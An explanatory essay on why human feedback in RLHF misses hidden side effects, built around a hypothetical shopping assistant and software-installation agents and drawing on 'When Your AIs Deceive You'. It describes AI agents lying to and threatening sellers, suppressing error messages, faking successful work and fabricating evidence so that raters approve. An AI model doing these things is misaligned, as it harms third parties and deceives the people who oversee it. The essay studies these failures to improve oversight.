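# Why human feedback on AI systems misses hidden side effects, and what that means for specifying rewards

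## What does a person who rates an AI's work see, and what do they miss?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers use it for goals they cannot write down in code but people can recognise, such as a helpful answer or a well-run errand. The person who scores the work, called the rater, usually sees the result and perhaps some of the steps behind it, so they can approve work that caused harm they did not see.

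Suppose a user asks an AI shopping assistant to buy some goods as cheaply as possible. The assistant falsely tells one seller that a rival has offered half the price, and threatens another with a run of bad reviews. Both lower their prices. The user sees a low price and a receipt, and clicks the thumbs-up button. A developer who trains on that click rewards the lie and the threat along with the low price. This example is made up, but the University at Buffalo (2026) describes shopping agents that scan many products in seconds and compare prices across sellers. In separate tests, agents have lied to suppliers.

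### How approval becomes behaviour

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the AI system against that model.

A rater commonly sees two answers to the same request side by side and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes five-point scales, scores for single answers, and thumbs-up buttons. Some early projects offered raters eight grades of preference, then reduced each choice to a binary signal before training on it, which left out the rater's reasons. Raters may be paid contractors or ordinary users, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports growing interest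 in training directly on users' approval. Many teams use an AI model's judgements instead of people's, and according to Lambert nobody outside the leading developers knows how much the latest systems rely on each.

Human judgement is too slow to score everything an AI system does in training, which is why the reward model exists. It is a learned function that predicts how raters would score a piece of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the present form of the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over a typical pair. A contractor could prefer one clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair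 out. The reward model assigned a number to each moment of behaviour. Writing R(A) for the total over clip A, the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Fitting the model means adjusting R until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a prediction of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

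In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback. The reward model extended the raters' judgement to everything they had not watched, and it will also extend their blind spots.

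If an AI buys the same goods twice at the same price, once honestly and once with the help of a lie, a rater who sees only the receipts will judge the purchases equal. The reward function that best fits that judgement gives both the same total reward, so this comparison doesn't train the AI to prefer the honest one. If the lie had lowered the price, the rater would prefer the dishonest purchase. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that feedback based on partial observations can lead to deceptive behaviour.

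RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answer, for example against a known solution in mathematics. A program used as a rater can also miss side effects. If it compares an invoice with a target price, it has less information than the shopper does.

### Reward specification

Reward specification means deciding what the training signal scores, and so what the AI learns to bring about. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, uses "reward misspecification" for cases where the reward does not accurately capture the true objective. For example, a reward for low prices is misspecified if the user also cares how the assistant got them.

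Learning from human judgement was supposed to ease this problem, since nobody has to write the objective down. *AI Safety 101* compares the rater to a diner who can tell whether a dish is good without knowing how to cook. The comparison also shows the method's limit, because the diner can't tell by tasting the dish whether the cook stole the fish. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that a learned reward model is itself only a proxy for human preferences. A developer who shows raters only receipts has specified a reward for good receipts, whatever they intended.

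Economists have long studied a version of this problem as the principal-agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it observes imperfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the two problems are closely related.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that subtle errors in a specification can have unacceptable results when a system optimises rigidly for its objective as written. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, since much depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. For example, an assistant that can only sort listings by price cannot lie to anyone, but if it can also send messages, the same reward leaves room for fraud. The same work cautions that the objective is not to blame for every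 bad outcome, because a system may also have learned the wrong thing from a sound objective or carried out its task badly.

### What counts as a side effect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, so the robot may cause a major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect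 what people want.

Later definitions differ in breadth. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) defines them as a difference between the outcome and the designer's intent, which would also include plain failure. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar define negative side effects more narrowly, as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. Their example is a self-driving car that drives through puddles at speed and soaks pedestrians, which is optimal if only travel time counts.

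The narrower definition suits the shopping assistant, provided that it covers harm done as a means to the goal as well as harm done along the way. The vase breaks incidentally, whereas the lie is how the assistant lowers the price, but the user would care about both effects and asked for neither. A hidden side effect, then, is an effect of the AI's actions that the rater would care about but does not observe. Saisubramanian and colleagues also list observability among the properties of side effects, but they mean what the AI system can observe. The assistant may have a full record of what it wrote to the sellers, while the shopper has none.

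*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already connected side effects with raters in its discussion of "scalable oversight". Ideally, training would reward whatever a user would approve of after examining the result for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every example, so developers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy when they see the cleaned office. Amodei and colleagues observed that these checks may miss side effects that the longer examination would have penalised.

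### Why the rater does not see it

Raters often see the outcome of an AI's work but not the actions that produced it, as when a shopper gets a receipt but not the agent's correspondence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes the simplest form of work with AI agents as one in which a person gives a high-level instruction and waits for the outcome while the agent handles everything in between. Researchers call the rater's position partial observability, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* predicts that it will become the default for people who evaluate language assistants. It is worse than checking a small sample, because a rater who watches a few whole transactions has some chance of catching a habit of lying, while one who sees only receipts has almost no chance, even with a thousand of them.

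The harm can also fall on someone the developer doesn't ask for a rating, such as the seller who was lied to. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the aim behind avoiding side effects is to avoid what economists call negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction or without a say in it. Asking those people would help only if they knew what had happened to them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bargained over real belongings on behalf of employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic secretly varied which model represented whom, and people with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes. People with weaker agents had no idea that they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The experiment compared stronger and weaker agents and did not test deceit, but it shows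 that asking the losing side of a bargain may not reveal the loss.

A person may also rate the work before its side effects appear. The shopper rates the purchase when the receipt arrives, but the seller may learn weeks later that the rival offer never existed and refuse to deal with the shopper again. Saisubramanian and colleagues list delayed feedback as an obstacle to learning about side effects. They also describe harms discovered only in use, such as a robot vacuum cleaner catching the hair of a person lying on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

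Finally, a rater can have the complete record and still miss problems in it. Suppose the shopper receives every message the assistant sent, but there are four hundred of them, in three languages. Casper and colleagues point out that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observability even when all the information is there, and raters paid per example have a reason to hurry. They also cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

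Their survey classes partial observability as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address it, and the inability to judge difficult work as fundamental, meaning that it calls for something other than RLHF. They describe the line between the two categories as soft. Classing partial observability as tractable seems most plausible where a developer could show the rater more. It is less obviously right for a harm that has not happened yet, or for one that only a stranger could report.

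### Failed work, and harm that the rater accepts

Failed work that looks finished raises a different problem. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, where it appeared to be making progress. Language-model agents can also make failed work look successful, and *DecepEval* (2026) tests whether they hide earlier failures or fabricate intermediate evidence on long tasks. In such cases the user has not received what they asked for, and a closer look at the result could reveal this. The shopping assistant, by contrast, delivered real goods at a low price, so the shopper will find nothing wrong with the purchase however carefully they inspect it.

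A harm is also not hidden if the rater sees it and approves anyway. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that users may accept a side effect, such as splashing pedestrians, once they learn that it is unavoidable because every road to the destination has puddles. Some people will accept worse. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports research on people whose bots negotiate for them. Exposure to tough negotiators led participants who had wanted fair dealing to endorse deception. If a shopper reads a bot's lies and still clicks thumbs-up, the feedback accurately shows what the shopper thinks. The problem is the shopper's standards, and a fuller record of the bot's actions would not fix it.

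The question is whether any feedback from a shopper who would object to the assistant's lies to sellers, but never sees them, can teach it not to lie. Three claims about this are easy to confuse. If the rater sees only receipts, it follows almost at once that the lies go unpunished. Training actively favours lying only if the lies also improve what the rater sees. The claim that no feedback scheme could ever correct the behaviour is far stronger, because it would have to hold for raters who see more of the record or give their verdict later, and even for a developer who knows exactly what the rater missed and allows for it.

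## Why does feedback on visible results reward hidden harm?

Two behaviors that look the same to the rater get the same feedback, no matter how much feedback the developer collects. If an honest shopping assistant and a lying one both bring back a $60 receipt, the feedback favors neither, so whether the model lies depends on other influences, such as habits from earlier training.

Partial monitoring, a branch of learning theory, makes this argument precise. It studies a learner who repeatedly chooses among actions and whose feedback may not reveal the loss from each choice. Performance is usually measured by regret, the total loss compared with making the best choice every time. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) calls such a problem easy if the learner can get the information it needs with little extra loss, hard if getting it adds a large loss, and hopeless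 if no information can identify the best action, for example because two actions bring the same feedback. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves that worst-case regret over n rounds grows roughly as n^(1/2) in easy problems, as n^(2/3) in hard ones, and at least in proportion to n in hopeless ones. If an assistant goes from a thousand purchases to a million, its worst-case regret grows about 32-fold in an easy problem, 100-fold in a hard one and 1,000-fold in a hopeless one. The average regret per purchase therefore shrinks in easy and hard problems but not in hopeless ones.

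The shopper's problem is hopeless only if no available action would ever expose the lie. If somebody can pay an investigator to phone the seller occasionally, the problem becomes hard, meaning expensive but learnable.

Matters are worse when the lie also lowers the price, because training may then favour it.

### What the rater believes about the part they missed

Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues analysed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The rater in their model knows that they see only part of what happened, and cares about all of it. On seeing an observation o, such as a receipt, they assign a probability B(h | o) to each history h that might lie behind it. Each history has a true return G(h), its total value by the rater's own standards. The apparent return of the observation is the average of those values, weighted by the rater's belief:

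apparent return of o = sum over all h of B(h | o) × G(h).

The rater then compares two observations by the rule Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, but with apparent returns in place of the clips' totals. A number β multiplies the difference between the apparent returns and measures how reliably the rater picks the option that seems better to them.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. It trains the reward model to score full histories in a way that fits the rater's preferences between them. If P is the chance that the rater prefers the first of two histories, then log(P / (1 − P)), divided by β, equals the difference between their apparent returns. Comparing every history with one fixed history therefore recovers all the apparent returns, up to a constant that does not affect their order. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the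 apparent return, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average apparent return. The researchers write J_obs(π) for that average under a policy π, and J(π) for the average true return. They extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The model favors RLHF by assuming that the rater has stable values, makes errors of a known mathematical form and has unlimited patience. Real people fit these assumptions less well, and the researchers expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

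### A $100 purchase

Suppose the goods are listed at $100. Honest haggling cuts the price to $80. Lying cuts it to $60 but harms the seller, and the shopper would count that harm as a $50 loss if they knew about it. The true return, dollars saved minus harm done, is 20 for haggling and 40 − 50 = −10 for lying.

The shopper sees only the receipt. Some sellers will come down to $60 without hearing any lies, so a $60 receipt doesn't settle the matter. If the shopper suspects a lie with probability p, the apparent return is

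(1 − p) × 40 + p × (−10) = 40 − 50p.

An $80 receipt arouses no suspicion, so the shopper correctly values it at 20. The shopper values a suspicious bargain at 40 − 50p, where p is the chance they give to its being crooked. The feedback therefore favours lying whenever 40 − 50p is more than 20, which happens when p is below 0.4, so even a shopper who believes that a third of such bargains are crooked will train the assistant to lie.

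At p = 0.1, the lie appears to be worth $35, which is $45 too high. If ten dollars counts as one point on the scale behind the shopper's choices, the lie scores 1.5 points higher than honest haggling, and the shopper will prefer it in about 82% of comparisons.

A more suspicious shopper makes the opposite error. Suppose p is 0.5 and this seller would have accepted $60 from an honest buyer. The honest purchase is worth 40 but appears to be worth only 15. The assistant could spend $10 documenting that it told no lies, perhaps by paying the seller for a signed statement. That lowers the true return to 30, but the proof removes all suspicion, so the apparent return is also 30. Training therefore favours buying the statement, although it wastes $10 of the shopper's money, and would do so whenever p is above 0.2.

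| Course of action | True return | Apparent return if p = 0.1 | Apparent return if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggle honestly, pay $80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lie, pay $60 | −10 | 35 | 15 |
| Haggle honestly, pay $60 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Haggle honestly, pay $60, spend $10 on proof | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Suspicion alone is a poor remedy. At p = 0.5, lying no longer raises the assistant's score, but without proof the honest $60 bargain also scores below the $80 purchase, so the assistant learns to turn down good deals. When proof is available, the shopper ends up with 30, which is better than paying $80 and far better than the lie. The $10 spent on proof is a waste only compared with an honest bargain that the shopper could not have recognised without it.

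### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives these two errors formal definitions. Write G_obs(h) for the apparent return of whatever the rater sees when history h occurs. The overestimation error and the underestimation error are

E⁺(h) = max(0, G_obs(h) − G(h)) and E⁻(h) = max(0, G(h) − G_obs(h)).

At most one of them is above zero for any given history. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are their averages over the histories that a policy π produces. The definitions compare a policy π with π*, the policy that is best by the rater's true standards:

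- π shows deceptive inflation if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The rater overestimates it by more than they would overestimate the best policy, and it looks better to them.
- π shows overjustification if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The rater underestimates it by less than they would underestimate the best policy, and it is in fact worse.

If the choice is between lying and paying $80, lying at p = 0.1 is deceptive inflation because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 45 and the apparent return from 20 to 35. Paying for proof at p = 0.5 is overjustification because it cuts the underestimation error from 25 to 0 and the true return from 40 to 30.

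In episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both behaviors with the example of a boy whose parents have asked him to clean the house, but who would rather play. The boy sweeps the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He also takes a longer route between rooms so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, will see him carrying the broom. This is overjustification, and it is slower and more annoying than just cleaning.

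The definitions do not require the AI to intend anything or to model what the rater believes. Emmons described the deception as something a system can learn by trial and error. If hiding dirt brings approval, training will strengthen the habit. Because a rater may misjudge even the best policy, the definition of deceptive inflation counts only overestimation beyond what would occur under that policy.

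Overjustification can sound like a virtue because it leaves the rater better informed. Filan suggested that he might welcome an AI that worked to keep him informed, and Emmons agreed that overjustification was more a trade-off between two things people want than a new danger. He also accepted the description of it as a tax on caution, since people who have reason to fear deception must give up something else they want to get proof.

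### Why one of the two must occur

Theorem 4.5, the main result of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, applies when observations are deterministic, meaning that a given history always produces the same observation. It compares π_obs, a policy that is optimal by the standard of RLHF, with π*, a truly optimal policy. If neither policy is optimal by both standards, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

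The proof takes only a few lines. For every history, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over the histories that a policy produces gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Replacing π* with π_obs raises the apparent return J_obs, because RLHF prefers π_obs, and lowers the true return J, because π* was the best policy. J_obs − J therefore rises. Since it equals E⁺ − E⁻, E⁺ must go up or E⁻ must go down. An increase in E⁺ together with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and a decrease in E⁻ together with a lower true return is called overjustification.

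In the purchase example, the lie at p = 0.1 looks 15 better than honest haggling but is actually 30 worse, and the difference of 45 is the overestimate. Paying for proof at p = 0.5 looks 15 better than honest haggling but is actually 10 worse, because the shopper underestimated honest haggling by 25.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A policy's evaluation error is its apparent return minus its true return. If RLHF selects a policy worse than the best one, the selected policy's evaluation error must exceed the best policy's by at least the true value lost. Developers can therefore limit the loss by keeping evaluation errors similar across policies. If those errors never differed by more than $5 between policies, training on the rater's feedback could never cost the shopper more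 than $5 per purchase.

Deterministic observations can still be ambiguous, since many histories may produce the same receipt. The assumption that observations are deterministic matters because it guarantees that the reward model learns the apparent return. If the same lie sometimes left a clean receipt and sometimes led to a complaint from the seller, the rater's choices would average over both outcomes. The log odds of an average differ from the average of the log odds, so the step that recovers the apparent return would fail. The arithmetic of the proof holds without the assumption, for any two policies where one is truly worse but looks better. Emmons therefore expected the same trade-off wherever a system maximises people's belief about how good things are, though he wanted to check the mathematics. Filan added that people who simply pick whichever product looks best would face the trade-off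 too, even if the system is not optimising anything.

RLHF can still produce honest behavior under the theorem. If the only options are the lie and the $80 purchase, a shopper with p = 0.45 will train the assistant to haggle honestly. An overestimated policy is also not necessarily a bad one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives small examples in which the chosen action is better or worse than it seems and is or is not the best available, covering all four combinations. In one, the best action looks the same as a terrible one, so RLHF settles on a decent action that the rater underrates. In another, the policy hides bad luck, or gives up reward to reveal good luck, although it had no control over the luck.

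### The hidden error message

In the researchers' examples, an AI agent installs software while the user reads a log of the results. In the first, the agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. The drivers are worth 1 to the user, and a successful CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, since it may break something else. The agent can also add a short instruction, `2>/dev/null`, which discards any error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, by an amount r.

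If the attempt fails openly, the log shows the error and the user scores the whole job at 1 − 5 = −4. If it fails with the errors suppressed, the log shows only that the drivers went in, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there. Let p_hide be the user's suspicion, on reading such a log, that it conceals a failure. The apparent return is 1 − p_hide × (5 + r). Hiding the error beats admitting it whenever this is more than −4, that is, whenever

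p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is five sixths, so a user who is 80% sure that the short log conceals a failure will still reward the agent for concealing it. The short log leaves a 20% chance that nothing failed, while an open error message makes the failure certain. With r = 5, the threshold falls to one half.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, with r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5. Installing openly has an average true return of 3.5. Installing with errors suppressed has an average true return of 3 but an apparent return of 4.5, so RLHF selects it. The true loss is only 0.5 here, but the user rates the worse policy more highly.

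If the chance of success is below one in three, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop. Standard RLHF can't learn that policy if success is possible at all, however suspicious the user is. A secret attempt either succeeds, which the user sees and likes, or fails and leaves the same log as stopping would, so on average it looks better to the user than stopping. With a 10% chance of success and a very suspicious user (p_hide = 0.9), the agent learns to attempt the installation openly, because the user would suspect that the log left by stopping hid a failure. Its average return is −2.5, whereas stopping would earn 1.

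In the second example the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. The agent can ask for a verbose log, which proves that the installation worked but costs the user r in clutter. If the log does not mention NumPy, the user believes with probability p_default that it went in quietly. Let s be the chance that the installation succeeds, high enough for a quiet attempt to be the best policy. The threshold is now

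q = (s × (6 − r) − 1) / 5,

which comes to 0.3 when s = 0.5 and r = 1. A user who is more trusting than that trains the agent to skip NumPy and take credit for it anyway. A less trusting user trains it to fill the log with unwanted detail. No level of trust makes the quiet installation come out on top. The quiet attempt can fail visibly, while doing nothing earns the same benefit of the doubt at no risk.

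The researchers checked these thresholds by simulation. They fitted reward models to a synthetic user's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible histories, and computed the best policy for each fitted model. In the CUDA example, the agent switched behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four of the settings they tried. This confirms the algebra for a simulated rater who behaves as the model assumes. Other experiments address whether language models trained on real people's judgements behave the same way.

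Ordinary programming errors, as well as training, can make a log look clean. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) records silent failures in the software around a working AI agent. One summary function counted only checks that reported a failure and ignored those that had crashed, so the audit reported that all was well despite many crashed checks. In another case, 67 checks ran empty code and passed for months. A user who rated the agent on such logs would be rewarding whatever the errors concealed, even though nobody was being deceptive.

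### Could the rater simply rate differently?

The rater in these examples scores each observation by its expected value. Another habit, such as marking down every suspiciously good bargain, might produce better behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* includes a counterexample that assumes only one thing about how the rater chooses, which is that the probabilities of preferring each of the two options add up to one.

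In the purchase example, suppose the assistant can accept a price of $80 at once, lie and be certain of paying $60, or bargain honestly for $60, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends at $80. Honest bargaining is the best option, with an average return of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38. But the rater sees only the price, and no way of rating the receipts makes honest bargaining score higher than both alternatives. If the ratings favour $60 receipts, lying scores highest because it always produces one. If they favour $80 receipts, accepting $80 at once scores highest. If they treat both receipts equally, all three options tie and training favours none of them.

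This is a limited form of the claim that feedback could never correct the behaviour. It applies when the rater sees only prices and the developer runs standard RLHF on the ratings without allowing for what the rater missed.

### A rater who knows the policy exactly

A rater can give correct feedback without seeing anything if they know the AI's exact policy, know how the environment responds to it, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that the average apparent return equals the average true return under these conditions.

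Suppose the assistant always pays $60 and lies in 20% of its purchases. A shopper who knows this sets p at 0.2 and values every receipt at 30. Each individual score is wrong, because honest purchases are worth 40 and dishonest ones −10. But the shopper underestimates 80% of the purchases by 10 and overestimates 20% by 40, so the errors cancel and the average score matches the policy's true average of 30. If the assistant began to lie every time, the shopper would know that too and would score every $60 receipt at −10.

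The result depends on the rater's belief changing with the policy. If the shopper settles on p = 0.2 because that is how often the assistant lies today, and the assistant then starts to lie every time, the shopper still values each receipt at 30. The belief was accurate when the shopper formed it, but it doesn't prevent training from making the assistant lie more. This is why even a perfectly calibrated rater gives poor feedback on a robot that works in a room without a camera, as Emmons told Filan.

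Raters have difficulty keeping their beliefs about the policy accurate, because their ratings change it. As Filan pointed out, a rater who thinks there is an 80% chance of deception may train a system that puts its effort into showing that it isn't deceptive, while one who puts the chance at 1% may train a system that deceives. To be right, a rater needs a belief that produces a system matching it. Raters also have to give their ratings before training finishes, so their old beliefs keep shaping the policy long after those beliefs stop being true.

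People are also bad at predicting what language models will do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how well it will answer others. These judgments followed a predictable pattern but did not match the models' actual performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. The paper studied ability, not honesty, but someone who misjudges which questions a model will get right is unlikely to know how often it lies to sellers.

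Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, call it unrealistic to assume that raters hold a probability for every possible history. They suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether the price was low or the seller was treated fairly. They add that even a rater who had the full history and could judge every feature of it might be unable to say, as a number, how much each one matters to them.

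Lang and Forré nevertheless see a use for imperfect beliefs. A developer who knows what the rater believed can apply the feedback to the behaviour the rater imagined instead of what the AI actually did. If a shopper approves of a $60 receipt because they imagine an honest bargain, their approval is good evidence that they like honest bargains. Standard RLHF mistakenly treats it as approval of the lie.

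## If we know what the rater cannot see, can we work out what they want?

If a developer treated each rating as a judgment of what the rater imagined, they could infer the rater's values and train the AI on those instead of on the ratings. For the shopping assistant, the developer would use ratings of receipts to estimate how much the shopper minds a lie, then search the assistant's messages for lies and penalize it for each one.

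*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses this fix under generous assumptions. It assumes the developer knows what the rater believes on seeing each observation, knows the rule the rater uses to choose, and has unlimited comparisons. Even then, the ratings may not be enough to determine what the rater wants.

### One receipt, two unknown values

Write H for the value the shopper would put on an honest $60 purchase and L for the value they would put on a dishonest one. If they suspect a lie with probability 0.1, the ratings of a $60 receipt fix only its apparent return:

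0.9 × H + 0.1 × L = 35.

The shopper's real values, H = 40 and L = −10, satisfy this equation. So do H = 30 and L = 80, the values of someone who prizes lying. Both people would rate every receipt identically, so the developer could not tell them apart by collecting more ratings. A developer who chose the second pair would train the assistant to lie whenever it could.

Comparisons reveal only differences between values, so the developer also has to fix one value by choice, here the $80 purchase at 20.

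### What the ratings leave open

Theorem 5.2 of *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes everything that the ratings fail to settle. Let G be the rater's true return function, which gives the value of every possible history. Another return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ. This overlap between two sets is the return ambiguity.

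The belief matrix B has a row for each observation and a column for each history. Each entry is the probability the rater assigns to that history given that observation. Multiplying B by the values of the histories gives the apparent returns. The kernel of B, ker B, is the set of changes to those values that leave every apparent return unchanged. Lowering H by 10 and raising L by 90 is such a change, because 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90 = 0.

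The matrix Γ adds up the rewards for the states that a history passes through. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that can arise this way. If a change to G lies in im Γ and does not affect the ratings, the rater could hold either the original or the changed values. If zero is the only such change, the ratings determine G up to the constant.

The belief matrix is rarely enough by itself. When a given history always produces the same observation and at least two histories look alike, there are more histories than observations, so there are too few equations to determine every history's value. Requiring each history's value to be the sum of its rewards can make up for the missing equations, because it ties the values of different histories together.

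This happens in the NumPy example. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the ratings determine only an average of two values, that of a quiet installation and that of stopping after Python. But the user also sees NumPy fail openly, sometimes with Python already installed and sometimes without, and the difference between those ratings is the value of installing Python. From that the developer can work out the value of stopping after Python, and then the value of the quiet installation, so no ambiguity remains.

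We can't work out the user's preferences this way in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and neither kind of success appears in any other history. The ratings are therefore consistent with a user who places enormous value on success with error messages suppressed and correspondingly low value on ordinary success.

### A second clue

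Suppose that some $60 receipts arrive with a curt note from the seller. On seeing one, the shopper thinks it 60% likely that the assistant lied, and values the purchase at 10 on average. The developer now has two equations:

0.9 × H + 0.1 × L = 35

0.4 × H + 0.6 × L = 10.

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.5 × (H − L) = 25, so H − L = 50. Substituting back gives H = 40 and L = −10. The developer has recovered exactly what the shopper thinks of lying, even though the shopper has never seen a lie or knowingly rated one.

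A feedback scheme can therefore correct hidden harm in some cases. Ratings that don't penalize the lie, or that even reward it, can still contain enough information to show that the shopper would object to it.

The calculation works only if the shopper's suspicion differs between the two kinds of receipt, since otherwise the developer has the same equation twice. The shopper must also not care about the note itself. If they dislike curt notes by some unknown amount, there are three unknowns and only two equations.

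Incidental details can help reveal what a rater wants. In another example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, two hidden states look the same to the rater but tend to cause different delays before the next informative observation. The length of the delay changes how likely the rater thinks each state is, so ratings after short and long delays together reveal how much the rater values each one.

### Trying it on the installation tasks

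The researchers repeated their simulations of the two installation tasks with belief-aware learning, in which the formula for the user's choices includes what they actually believe. All ten training runs for each task led to the same policy.

| Task, chance of success and user's belief | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%, p_hide = 0.5 | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install openly |
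| CUDA, 10%, p_hide = 0.9 | Install openly | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50%, p_default = 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50%, p_default = 0.1 | Install with verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, and belief-aware learning found it in three. Belief-aware learning failed in one CUDA case because it could not tell how the user valued success with errors suppressed, and the values it settled on favoured suppressing them. The same ambiguity was present in the case where CUDA had a 10% chance of success, so the researchers attribute that success to luck. The theory predicts the other two successes, both in the NumPy task.

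A better policy may look worse to the user. With p_default at 0.9, the user would on average rate skipping NumPy at 5.5 and the quiet installation at 2.75, although their true returns are 1 and 3, respectively. A company that judged its product by thumbs-up clicks would think the repair had made the product worse.

Where ambiguity remains, allowing for the rater's beliefs can also do more harm than ignoring them. Suppose the shopper's suspicion of a plain $60 receipt is 0.5. Lying then has an apparent return of 15, and standard RLHF prefers the $80 purchase, worth 20. But the values H = 0 and L = 30 also average 15, so a developer who allows for the shopper's beliefs could infer those values and train the assistant to lie. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a similar example and calls for methods that pick out safe values from those that fit the ratings, or that act cautiously when several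 sets of values fit.

### How exact do the beliefs have to be?

Theorem 5.4 shows that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs are tolerable if the return ambiguity is zero. Suppose the developer's belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough. The inferred return function G̃ then satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q(‖(r(B)ᵀ r(B))⁻¹‖, ‖r(B)‖).

The double bars measure size, r(B) is the belief matrix restricted to the possible return functions, and Q is a fixed polynomial of degree five. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's average return, so training on the inferred values instead of the true ones can lower the rater's average return by at most twice that amount. The guarantee is weak when different observations produce nearly the same beliefs, because the inverse inside Q is then large.

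In the purchase example, the developer finds H − L by dividing the drop in apparent return by the rise in suspicion, which gives 25 / 0.5 = 50. If they put the shopper's suspicion of a plain receipt at 0.15 instead of 0.1, the rise becomes 0.45, and they infer that H is about 43 and L about −12, which is close enough to the true values.

Suppose the note raises the shopper's suspicion only from 0.1 to 0.2, so the apparent return drops from 35 to 30. The same mistake about the plain receipt leads the developer to divide 5 by 0.05 and infer H = 50 and L = −50. If they instead put the suspicion of a plain receipt at 0.25, they infer H = 10 and L = 110, and train the assistant to lie. Both mistakes are too large for the theorem to cover, because the size of mistake it allows depends on how far apart the rater's beliefs are.

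### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace the belief matrix with beliefs about features. In their model, each history has a list of feature strengths, such as how badly the seller was treated. Its true return is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by the value the rater puts on that feature. The rater scores an observation the same way, but uses the strengths they believe are present.

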